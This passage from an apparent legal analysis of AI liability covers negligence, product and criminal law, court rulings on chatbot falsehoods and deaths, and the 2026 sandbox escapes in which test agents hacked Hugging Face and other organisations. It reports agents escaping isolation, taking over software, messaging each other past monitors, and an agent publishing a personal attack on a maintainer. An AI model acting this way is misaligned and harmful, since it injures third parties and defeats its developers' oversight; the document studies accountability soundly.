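Both rules also depend on the developer being able to pay. A start-up with assets of $100 million cannot lose more than that, so its expected loss from a 1% chance of failure is only $1 million. The start-up would save money by skipping the $2 million check under either rule.

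Finding the figures is the harder problem in practice. Nobody has used a new agent for long enough to know whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 0.01%. At 0.01%, the expected harm is only $50,000, so the $2 million check would waste money. Judges and juries would have to rely on rougher evidence, such as the developer's own tests and what its competitors did.

### Negligence: causation and proof

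A model's output depends on its training data, its parameters, the software connected to it and what its users do. Fraser notes that nobody can trace an accident back to a single technical cause. A claimant usually doesn't have to, but she does have to show that the harm probably would not have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care.

In the drug-stock example, the missing check would have prevented four failures out of five. If the agent fails without it, the omission was probably to blame, whatever happened inside the model. But this reasoning doesn't help victims when the missing precaution was weaker. Suppose a $1 million check would have cut the risk only from 1% to 0.6%. Omitting it was careless, because it would have saved $2 million in expected harm, but it would have prevented only two failures out of five. On these figures alone, every victim would fail to prove causation,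 and a developer that was careless every time would never pay damages. Courts have relaxed the ordinary rule for some industrial diseases, where workers could not show which employer's dust had made them ill. They could do the same for AI, but they have usually kept such exceptions narrow.

Liability is also harder to establish when several firms are involved. Ayres and Balkin describe a chain in which one company trains a model, a second adapts it and a third offers it to the public. They would give each company a duty that depends on its role, as the law does for firms that make different parts of a product. A claimant would still have to find out which company was careless.

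Most of the evidence will be in the developer's files. Ramakrishnan expects that victims of egregious behaviour, such as a chatbot urging a teenager to kill himself, will usually find enough in those files to get their case to a jury. He worries about the expense, which reduces what victims can get in a settlement and may stop some from suing.

He would let a jury infer carelessness from a model's clear malfunction, without expert evidence about how the developer built it. Courts already allow a similar inference when a barrel falls out of a warehouse window onto a passer-by, because barrels rarely fall when people handle them properly. A bolder version of his proposal would make the developer prove that it had been careful. The comparison with the barrel is imperfect, because even a careful developer cannot build a model that never malfunctions. That is a reason to prefer the milder version,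 which allows the jury to draw the inference but does not require it. Either version would put pressure on the developer to explain its conduct in court, a part of Bovens's test that a duty to pay alone does not meet.

Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers. A company that studies a risk creates documents showing that it knew about the risk, and a claimant can use them against it. Ramakrishnan finds this especially worrying for AI, because society relies heavily on developers to discover what their models might do. He concludes that lawsuits after harm occurs cannot replace regulation beforehand.

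### Is a model a defective product?

Product liability can spare the victim from proving carelessness, but it applies only to products. Ramakrishnan finds that no American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. Judges could decide that it is a product without waiting for a legislature. The first court to rule on the question for this kind of AI was more willing than Ramakrishnan to treat it as a product.

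The victim must then show a defect. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose guidance many judges follow, recognises defects in manufacturing, in design, and in instructions or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle, and the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. This rule will rarely help a victim of AI, because the copies of a model are identical. If one copy behaves dangerously, the fault probably lies in the design.

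Product liability for design defects is less strict than its reputation suggests. The newsletter essay *How Should AI Liability Work* explains that the institute's 1998 guidance adopted a "risk-utility" test, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. The court weighs a design's danger against its usefulness, so a victim who sued under product liability to avoid arguing over the $2 million check could end up arguing over it anyway.

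Another test is whether the product was as safe as consumers could legitimately expect. This test works well for the chatbot that urges a teenager to kill himself, because nobody expects a product to do that. It is less useful for an agent that manages a hospital's drug stocks, because people have had little time to form expectations about how reliable it should be.

Product liability also does not cover harm from AI that nobody has sold. Ramakrishnan lists models that developers use internally, stolen models, and many of the models that developers release for free. If a company's agent breaks into a stranger's computers during a test, the company has not supplied a product to anyone. Negligence has no such limit, which is one of his main reasons for preferring it.

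Yao would divide the cases by how the user and the system interacted. If a person uses the AI as a tool, the ordinary law of defects and warnings applies. If the person and the AI plan the harmful activity together, Yao compares them to people who act in concert, for whom the common law already has rules. Yao treats "autonomous drift" as a separate type. The insulin case seems to be of this type, because the hospital used the agent for a legitimate purpose and had no part in planning the cancellation.

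### Can software be an agent in law?

Companies call these systems "agents", but in law an agent is normally a person who agrees to act for someone else. Contract law has partly moved away from that definition. Ayres and Balkin cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. Under that statute, a traveller whose AI agent booked a non-refundable flight would not be able to escape the contract merely by saying she never saw the booking.

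Vicarious liability is more difficult because it makes an employer pay for someone else's wrong, so a court would need to decide whether the software itself had been careless. It isn't obvious what standard the court should use. If the standard were a competent pharmacist, a hospital could escape liability when its software missed a pattern across ten thousand orders that no pharmacist would have spotted but any similar program would. If the standard were other software, it would rise with every new release, and a hospital might be liable merely for using last year's model. Ramakrishnan thinks that vicarious liability for the "torts" of AI models faces serious conceptual problems of this sort, and would rather extend the developer's own duty of care.

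It may also be unclear whom the agent works for. The hospital gives it instructions, but the developer may be able to change its behaviour with an update. Employers are generally not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, and the hospital could argue that it had hired the developer's agent much as it might hire an outside cleaning firm.

A court could avoid these puzzles by treating the software as a tool. David Vladeck's *Machines Without Principals* describes machines as agents or instruments of the people and companies that the law can hold to account, because machines have no legal personhood. He adds that fully autonomous machines may be quite different. In the insulin case, if the software counts as the hospital's employee, the hospital pays for the software's errors even if the managers did nothing wrong. If it counts as a tool, the patient generally has to prove negligence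 by showing that the hospital was careless in choosing or using it.

### Criminal intent

Criminal law depends most heavily on what a person intended or knew. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At a Senate hearing that September, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the incident would make them read like an indictment that contained the defendant's own confession.

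But nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in. Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors using the main federal hacking statute must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. In Ohm's rewritten report, the employee who carries out the break-in also has the guilty mind, but in the real case no human both carried out the break-in and had a guilty mind.

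Prosecutors could look instead at what people knew when they set the agents running. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it didn't know that its agents might behave this way. This is a good argument that later companies acted recklessly, but a weaker one that they acted knowingly. A company may know that its agents sometimes break into other people's computers without knowing that they will do so in a particular test.

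Ayres and Balkin's solution is also harder to defend in criminal cases. They justify objective standards by saying that AI programs have no liberty to protect, but an engineer who faces prison does. Judges have less room to adapt criminal law because they generally resolve doubts about a statute's meaning in the defendant's favour. For crimes that require intent, legislatures would probably have to make any change.

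### What practitioners see going wrong

All of these doctrines assume that the victim can find a person or company to sue. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions contain no such actor, and that no amount of effort will produce one unless the arrangement changes. They identified 20 mechanisms in nine categories, drawing on 15 academic papers and interviews with 27 AI professionals: 13 with technical jobs, seven from law, and seven who work on the social side of the technology.

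Some of the mechanisms are familiar from other industries. One engineer compared AI developers blaming a component supplier to Boeing doing the same. Other mechanisms are more specific to AI agents, which can create further agents faster than anyone can trace what each one did. Sometimes the person formally responsible for a system has no authority to stop it. Several interviewees described professionals who had never come across the ethical guidelines and standards for their work, a problem that did not appear in any of the 15 papers.

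The researchers then applied their list to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and found 17 of the 20 mechanisms. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its accounts used a human-sounding identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it.

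Interviews like these can show which obstacles practitioners notice, but not how often those obstacles defeat a legal claim. Nguyen and colleagues conducted the interviews for a broader project and recruited people through LinkedIn and personal contacts. They say that the number of passages on each mechanism does not measure how common that mechanism is, and that OpenClaw's high score may partly reflect their choice of an unusually autonomous system. As far as they could tell, nobody had considered legal action over the matplotlib incident, so the incident is not evidence that a court would have failed to provide a remedy.

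Several of the mechanisms also concern the fact that software cannot be punished, which is an obstacle only if the software is the defendant. Nguyen and colleagues write that where an AI system cannot answer for harm, governments can hold humans liable regardless of fault. That would help the maintainer only once somebody had found the agent's operator, so the unidentified operator is a more serious problem than the agent's inability to feel remorse.

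### How far can the common law adapt?

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, finds that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable while evidence on their risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. This is awkward for the common law, which judges usually develop only after somebody has been harmed and has sued.

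Ohm was more optimistic when he spoke to the senators. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he called the common law "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles of liability to new situations. He thought victims could rely on state tort law, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, could use its power to act against unfair or deceptive practices.

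But he conceded that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws and other criminal statutes. He also said that AI agents were "exposing gaps in the legal frameworks" that protect people and infrastructure from cyberattacks, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. He asked Congress to consider strict liability for agents that cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

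This would help victims who have been physically hurt but cannot prove carelessness. It would not help a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent, whom existing negligence law serves worst. She would still depend on judges to extend the duty of care. Ohm himself predicted "a lot of confusing case law" from this process and said that a clear statute would be preferable, Yuqing Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

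## What have courts decided so far?

Courts in several countries have ruled on chatbots that made false statements, software that screens job applicants, and a car whose driver-assistance system failed to prevent a fatal crash. The companies usually argued that someone or something else was responsible. They have usually lost, although many of the rulings are provisional.

### Google and the invented scam

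In January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam) for searches on the German online bookshop Verlagshaus24. Searching for the two together returned an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes from web pages, above the ordinary links. The summary began with "Yes" and linked the shop to dubious business practices and subscription traps. It also accused the shop of demanding money from customers who had already paid, and ended with advice for victims.

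The publishing house that runs the shop complained to Google through a lawyer on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process the email and pointed to an online form. Eight days later, a new search still produced much the same accusations. The publisher and a subsidiary asked for an injunction, and on 28 May Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of it. The judges found no connection between the publishers and the companies the AI had linked them to. The first source cited in the summary was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

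Google argued that it was only a search engine displaying other people's content. German courts have long held that a search engine generally has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation, because nobody can check the whole web. The Munich judges refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews, because the AI had written its own text and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could also have checked the summary against those pages. If Google were not liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since the linked sites had never made the accusations.

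Google must stop making the claims or face fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. If it doesn't pay, its managers can be detained. It must also pay 80% of the court costs. Google said it would appeal, Connor reported for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The judges treated the AI's text as Google's statement and applied the ordinary law on damaging statements to Google, without asking whether the AI had acted legally. This approach directly counters Veitch's claim that no legal category fits what an autonomous system does.

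The court treated the AI's unpredictability as a reason to restrain Google. Google argued that no injunction was necessary because machine learning had since changed the summaries. The judges replied that nobody could rule out the old claims reappearing. The ruling does not settle Matthias's view that unpredictability makes it unfair to blame the maker of a learning machine, because a German court can order someone to stop an infringement without finding them at fault. A claim for damages would usually require fault.

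The burden of proof also made a large difference. Google had to prove the truth of the factual claims that seriously damaged the publishers' reputation, and it could offer only customer reviews by unknown users. The publishers therefore didn't have to explain how the AI had produced the claims. They lost on a milder claim, that they worked with a debt collection agency, because they had the burden of proof on it and offered no evidence.

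Other German courts have been more favourable to Google. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) describes a case, decided by a regional court in Berlin four days after the Munich ruling, in which a perfume brand complained that AI Overviews were steering shoppers towards cheaper imitations of its scents. The court found that Google had not used the brand's trademarks in its own advertising, partly because the text stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to one of them. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that a Frankfurt court dismissed a case in September 2025 because the overview at issue was not false, though the court accepted that a false one could be unlawful. Google's liability may therefore depend on how far a summary departs from its sources.

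### "The AI did it"

When Jake Moffatt needed a flight after his grandmother died, Air Canada's chatbot told him he could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused him the refund. Before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline argued in effect that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions (Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). In February 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

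A German clinic's chatbot described two doctors as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which they were not, and a consumer association sued. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) reports that the clinic's operator denied responsibility for what the chatbot wrote. In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the operator responsible and said it would have been responsible even if the programmers had used only correct data. Careful preparation was therefore no defence against an order to stop the false claims. The judges allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the legal question was new, and the ruling was not yet final in June 2026.

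The developer can also be the defendant. Heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports that a Hamburg court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI in September 2025 after its chatbot Grok falsely claimed that taxpayers fund the campaign group Campact.

These results fit a general rule. In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) find that the law classes AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter, and that it normally traces harm done by an object to a person or company. They expect the rule to come under strain as systems become more autonomous and humanlike. But the defendants above tried to use the AI's supposed independence to escape a duty they would plainly have owed if an employee had written the same words.

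Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's recruitment software, and was rejected for all of them. He sued Workday for discrimination. Workday replied that its customers, not Workday, were the employers and made the hiring decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if, as Mobley alleged, they had delegated to it the job of rejecting candidates. Because the alleged agent was the company, she did not have to decide whether software can legally be an agent.

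Lin's reasoning matters because it can make a supplier liable to people with whom it has no contract. An employer might never learn why the software rejected a particular applicant, but the supplier can examine the software. In May 2025 Lin also let the age discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither decision established that the software discriminated.

### "Users can check"

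At the Munich hearing, Google argued that people know they should not blindly trust AI and can follow the links to check. The judges compared the AI Overview to a newspaper's front page. Under German law, a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes sense on its own, even if the article inside corrects it. The judges added that an overview would lose much of its usefulness if everyone had to check every link.

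Air Canada lost on similar grounds. The airline pointed out that another page of its website gave the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

OpenAI had more success in a Georgia case, which Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes as apparently the first lawsuit over defamatory chatbot content. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights organisation. ChatGPT generated a false accusation that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the organisation's money. Walters sued, and in May 2025 the court ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

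*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) identifies three independent grounds for the decision. One was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl was unusually well informed. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) notes that he sat on the organisation's board, had seen OpenAI's warnings about errors and knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The other two grounds were that Walters had shown neither the necessary fault nor any damages he could recover.

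The case would have been much harder for OpenAI if an employer had read the accusation and refused to hire Walters. The Georgia court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings to users, while the Munich judges found no sign in Google's overview itself that it might be unreliable. Google could add a warning there, but neither court decided whether a line of small print should excuse a serious accusation.

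Defendants make the same defence when the harm is physical. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he was supposed to watch the road and had his foot on the accelerator.

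In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put two-thirds of the responsibility on McGee and one-third on Tesla. The jury valued the victims' losses at $129 million, making Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The jury could accept that McGee was careless and still hold Tesla liable. A rule that the user must always check would have prevented this. The danger was foreseeable in Fraser's sense, because any carmaker could predict that some drivers would look away.

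### "It is speech"

American law protects speech more strongly than German law, which gives AI companies a defence even when an output is false. A public figure who sues for defamation must show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. *OpenAI Escapes Radio Host's Claim That ChatGPT Defamed Him* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that Walters failed this test too. The test suits newspapers, whose writers and editors have some idea whether a story is true. But when a model generates an accusation, there may be no one at the company who has read it.

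The conservative activist Robby Starbuck may have found a way around this problem. In December 2023 he complained publicly that Google's chatbot was spreading falsehoods about him. A Google employee tried to help, failed and resigned. Starbuck wrote to Google's legal department in July and August 2025. He alleges that in the following weeks Google's AI tools generated accusations against him of rape, stalking and taking part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Google does not contend that these statements were true.

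In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to identify who received the statements about him, show any damage or support his claim of actual malice. Warnings to Google about the statements could matter a great deal at trial, because the company would be in a worse position if it knew its system kept accusing him of crimes he didn't commit.

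Some of his evidence is much weaker. He alleges that Google's AI admitted giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and having a deliberate political bias. Google objected that he was relying on a system he himself calls a habitual liar. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) quotes Adams calling the bias theory "sensational", though she would not disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. Google's internal records would be far better evidence than a chatbot's statements about itself, and the suit may now force the company to produce them.

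The decision leaves the main question open. Google accepted, for the purposes of its motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Delaware's rules required Starbuck to show only that he could possibly succeed.

The Munich judges dealt with free expression more directly. They accepted that Google could invoke it and that German law protects even harsh and unfounded opinions. But they gave the protection less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm, expressed no human conviction, and rested on a false factual claim. Ayres and Balkin similarly argue, about American law, that software has no liberty for the courts to protect.

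The speech defence also came up in a case about a death. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after months of intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and Google, which had close ties to the company. Both companies argued that the First Amendment to the US constitution, which protects free speech, covered the conversations. In May 2025 the federal judge Anne Conway declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. But she let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive speech, so the argument could have returned later.

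### "It is not a product"

Character Technologies also argued that its app was not a product, because product liability traditionally covers physical things and not ideas. Conway allowed the product claims to go forward where they concerned the app's design, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas expressed in a conversation.

This distinction works well for an age check. It is harder to apply to the chatbot's manner, because a developer that trains a model to be affectionate and hard to leave is both designing the product and shaping its words. A higher court might have clarified the point, but in January 2026 Garcia and the companies told the court that they had agreed to settle.

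The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025, brought similar claims against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its formal answer that November, OpenAI blamed what it called his misuse of ChatGPT. It said he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safety measures, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than a hundred times to seek help.

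This defence resembles Tesla's, but it is less persuasive when the user is a distressed child. Safety measures exist partly for people who will try to get around them. The hundred referrals show that the safeguards worked to some extent, but they also suggest that the system had detected signs of danger many times while the conversations continued.

### Harm that never reaches a judge

Published rulings are a poor sample of the harm AI does, because some cases end without a ruling. A settlement may pay a family well, but it creates no precedent. Starbuck dropped an earlier suit against Meta over its chatbot before a court decided it.

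Several of the victories are also only partial. Conway, Lin and Adams allowed the claimants to continue but did not decide whether they were right. The Munich and Hamburg injunctions are interim measures and compensate nobody. The Tesla case is the only one of these in which a jury weighed the evidence and awarded damages for a death.

Many victims never find out that they have a claim. A publisher can search for its own name, but a job applicant who receives a standard rejection can't tell whether software or a recruiter made the decision. For search summaries, Schneier applies an error rate of about 10% to Google's five trillion searches a year and gets 16,000 erroneous summaries a second. This is too high because many searches produce no AI summary, and he accepts that most errors are harmless. But even if only one search in ten produced a summary, and only one erroneous summary in a million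 defamed somebody, there would be 50,000 defamatory summaries a year, compared with a handful of known lawsuits.

Suing also has to be worth the trouble. Many lawyers would charge more than the C$812 Moffatt won for an hour or two of work, and he got it because British Columbia has a cheap tribunal for small claims. Lawsuits by associations may be another solution. In the Hamm case, a consumer association sued over the false medical titles, so no patient had to discover the error, prove an injury or risk paying legal costs.

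Finally, every defendant in these cases was an identifiable company with a product or service in use, unlike the anonymous operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. The harms were also familiar: a false accusation, a broken promise, a rejected application, a car crash, and a child whom a product allegedly drew into danger. The rulings are therefore good evidence against the claim that courts cannot deal with AI in general, but much weaker evidence on whether they can deal with the ownerless agents that worry Veitch most.

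## Who answered for the AI break-ins of 2026?

OpenAI's test agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents over the next two months. These incidents are the closest real test of Veitch's claim so far. Software did things that would plainly be crimes if a person had done them, and apparently nobody had asked it to. But the incidents are easier than his hardest case, because the agents belonged to large companies that a court can summon.

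### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. To see the models' full ability, it had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking by its public models. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first public account that the models got out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. Most of the activity came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

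About 700 agents took part, according to a lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and copied four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's systems. Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. It had to rebuild the affected machines but saw no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

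In a technical report that August, OpenAI set out the sequence of events:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over a piece of internal software, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
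| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face and informs the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

OpenAI took eight days from the start of the break-in to notice that something was wrong, although its staff had seen the first warning sign almost eight weeks earlier. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges instead that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. The two accounts may be partly compatible, because OpenAI made the connection only after contacting Hugging Face about exposed login details. On either account, the victim had detected and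 stopped the attack before OpenAI knew about it.

### Other targets

Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for letting a model onto the internet, where it hacked another company, and that Google made a similar disclosure. OpenAI's agents had also reached RubyGems, a store of code that programmers share, the Wikimedia Foundation, and Australian government websites, from which they took data. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems.

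American public bodies were affected too. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits list several cases in their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). OpenAI's agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false report, and another got round a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Getting round a paywall is far less serious than taking over a company's servers.

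OpenAI told California's investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the state, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

### Was it a crime?

Prosecutors could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, only if a human knew about the unauthorised access. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the hacks. He thinks that even if an agent can intend something, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company.

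Michael Zweiback, a former cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. But the hacking statute's recklessness offence covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and then recklessly damages it, so prosecutors would still have to prove that somebody intended the access.

In eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo also doubts that a criminal case would succeed. He says a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain" that the crime would occur. This is stricter than the usual meaning of recklessness, which is knowingly taking an unreasonable risk. Proving that OpenAI's staff took such a risk would be much easier than proving they were almost sure their agents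 would attack another company.

OpenAI's own timeline shows why knowledge would be hard to prove. Staff who responded to the June alert saw that agents were leaving each other messages, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp its significance at the time. The takeover that staff discovered on 5 July involved software on OpenAI's own network, so knowing about it did not mean knowing that the agents would enter somebody else's. This is Bovens's problem of many hands, because different people knew different parts of the warning.

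Prosecutors might not bring charges anyway. By late September the FBI had not announced an investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, suggested to Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models to commit crimes. That approach would spare every company that had disclosed an incident, even if its testing was careless.

### A strong claim that nobody brought

Negligence looks much more promising, because Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in.

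Calo thinks OpenAI could point to the lack of legal precedent, but its agents had already escaped onto the internet in May and taken over internal software in June. OpenAI resumed the tests two days after shutting that software down. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy, a jury consultant, thinks jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards. The warnings in May and June would make it easier for jurors to reach those conclusions about OpenAI.

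OpenAI could have monitored the agents as well as isolating them, so their escape through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software would not be a good defence. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had a reason to switch off safeguards that make a model refuse to hack, since they would have spoiled the test, but a monitor that only alerted staff need not have done so. OpenAI's conclusion about the guardrails would also help Hugging Face prove causation if someone would have acted on the alert. The events of 27 June leave that in some doubt.

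Hugging Face might have had trouble suing for negligence, because the law limits claims for purely financial loss and its losses seem to have been mainly the cost of investigation and repair. Its lawyers could have answered that the agents interfered with its property, the servers.

No court will decide these questions unless Hugging Face sues. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said at the end of July that the company would not take legal action "at this time", and called for changes to the law instead. By then Hugging Face and OpenAI were working together on the investigation, and OpenAI had given Hugging Face special access to its models for cyber defence. A victim may have good commercial reasons not to sue, but the public then won't get a trial at which OpenAI's engineers have to testify.

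### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Others have sued instead. On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST accuses both of breaking California's computer crime law. That law covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes one to be accessed. LASST says OpenAI knew that hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

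LASST also relies on a California statute in force since January 2026. The statute bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. This is awkward for Veitch, because a legislature anticipated that companies would use this defence and removed it. But LASST must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly.

LASST must also show that it is entitled to sue. California's computer crime law gives that right to owners and lessees of the affected computers or data. The state's unfair competition law generally requires private claimants to have lost money or property. LASST did not own the servers. The nonprofits that sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX for unfair competition in November may have a similar problem.

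On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities for unfair competition and for creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. He calls the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its tests. Neither claim requires him to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

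Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it surrender any profits from the alleged violations, and fine each defendant $2,500 per violation. The total fine would depend on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted 80 incidents against each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted misleading statements to a million users, they would total $5 billion. If the total were near the bottom of that range, an order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than the fines.

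No court appears to have ruled in Bonta's case or LASST's by early December. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. According to the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic added in a November filing for its share offering that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies have an incentive to list every conceivable risk in such filings, so the filing is weak evidence of how a court would rule, but better evidence that a victim of a very large accident might not be paid even after winning.

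### Did OpenAI have to answer?

Bovens's test begins with an obligation to explain. OpenAI explained a great deal, including mistakes that claimants can now use against it, but it was not clearly obliged to. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that California's law on the most advanced AI models did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The company could largely decide what the public learned and when, which may be why the public heard of 27 incidents while the state heard of more than 80.

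Several bodies could ask questions about the break-ins. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the behaviour of AI models, to assess what its agents had done. Both groups have expertise that most officials lack, but OpenAI chose them and they cannot penalise it. Senator Josh Hawley opened a congressional investigation, and senators questioned legal experts at the September hearing. Members of Congress also cited the attack to support new bills.

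Bonta had the strongest power to demand answers, and served a subpoena on 30 September. He says OpenAI sent mostly public information, its own blog posts and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. If Bonta is right, even a large state with subpoena powers could not get a proper account within six weeks. His lawsuit gives him another way to get one, because a judge can order OpenAI to hand over documents and punish it for refusing.

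No court or regulator seems to have imposed consequences for the attack so far. OpenAI deactivated the prototype, which Floridi and Sanders might count as a sanction on the software itself. On 18 August, the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by trial and reward, the news site Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had again gained limited internet access.

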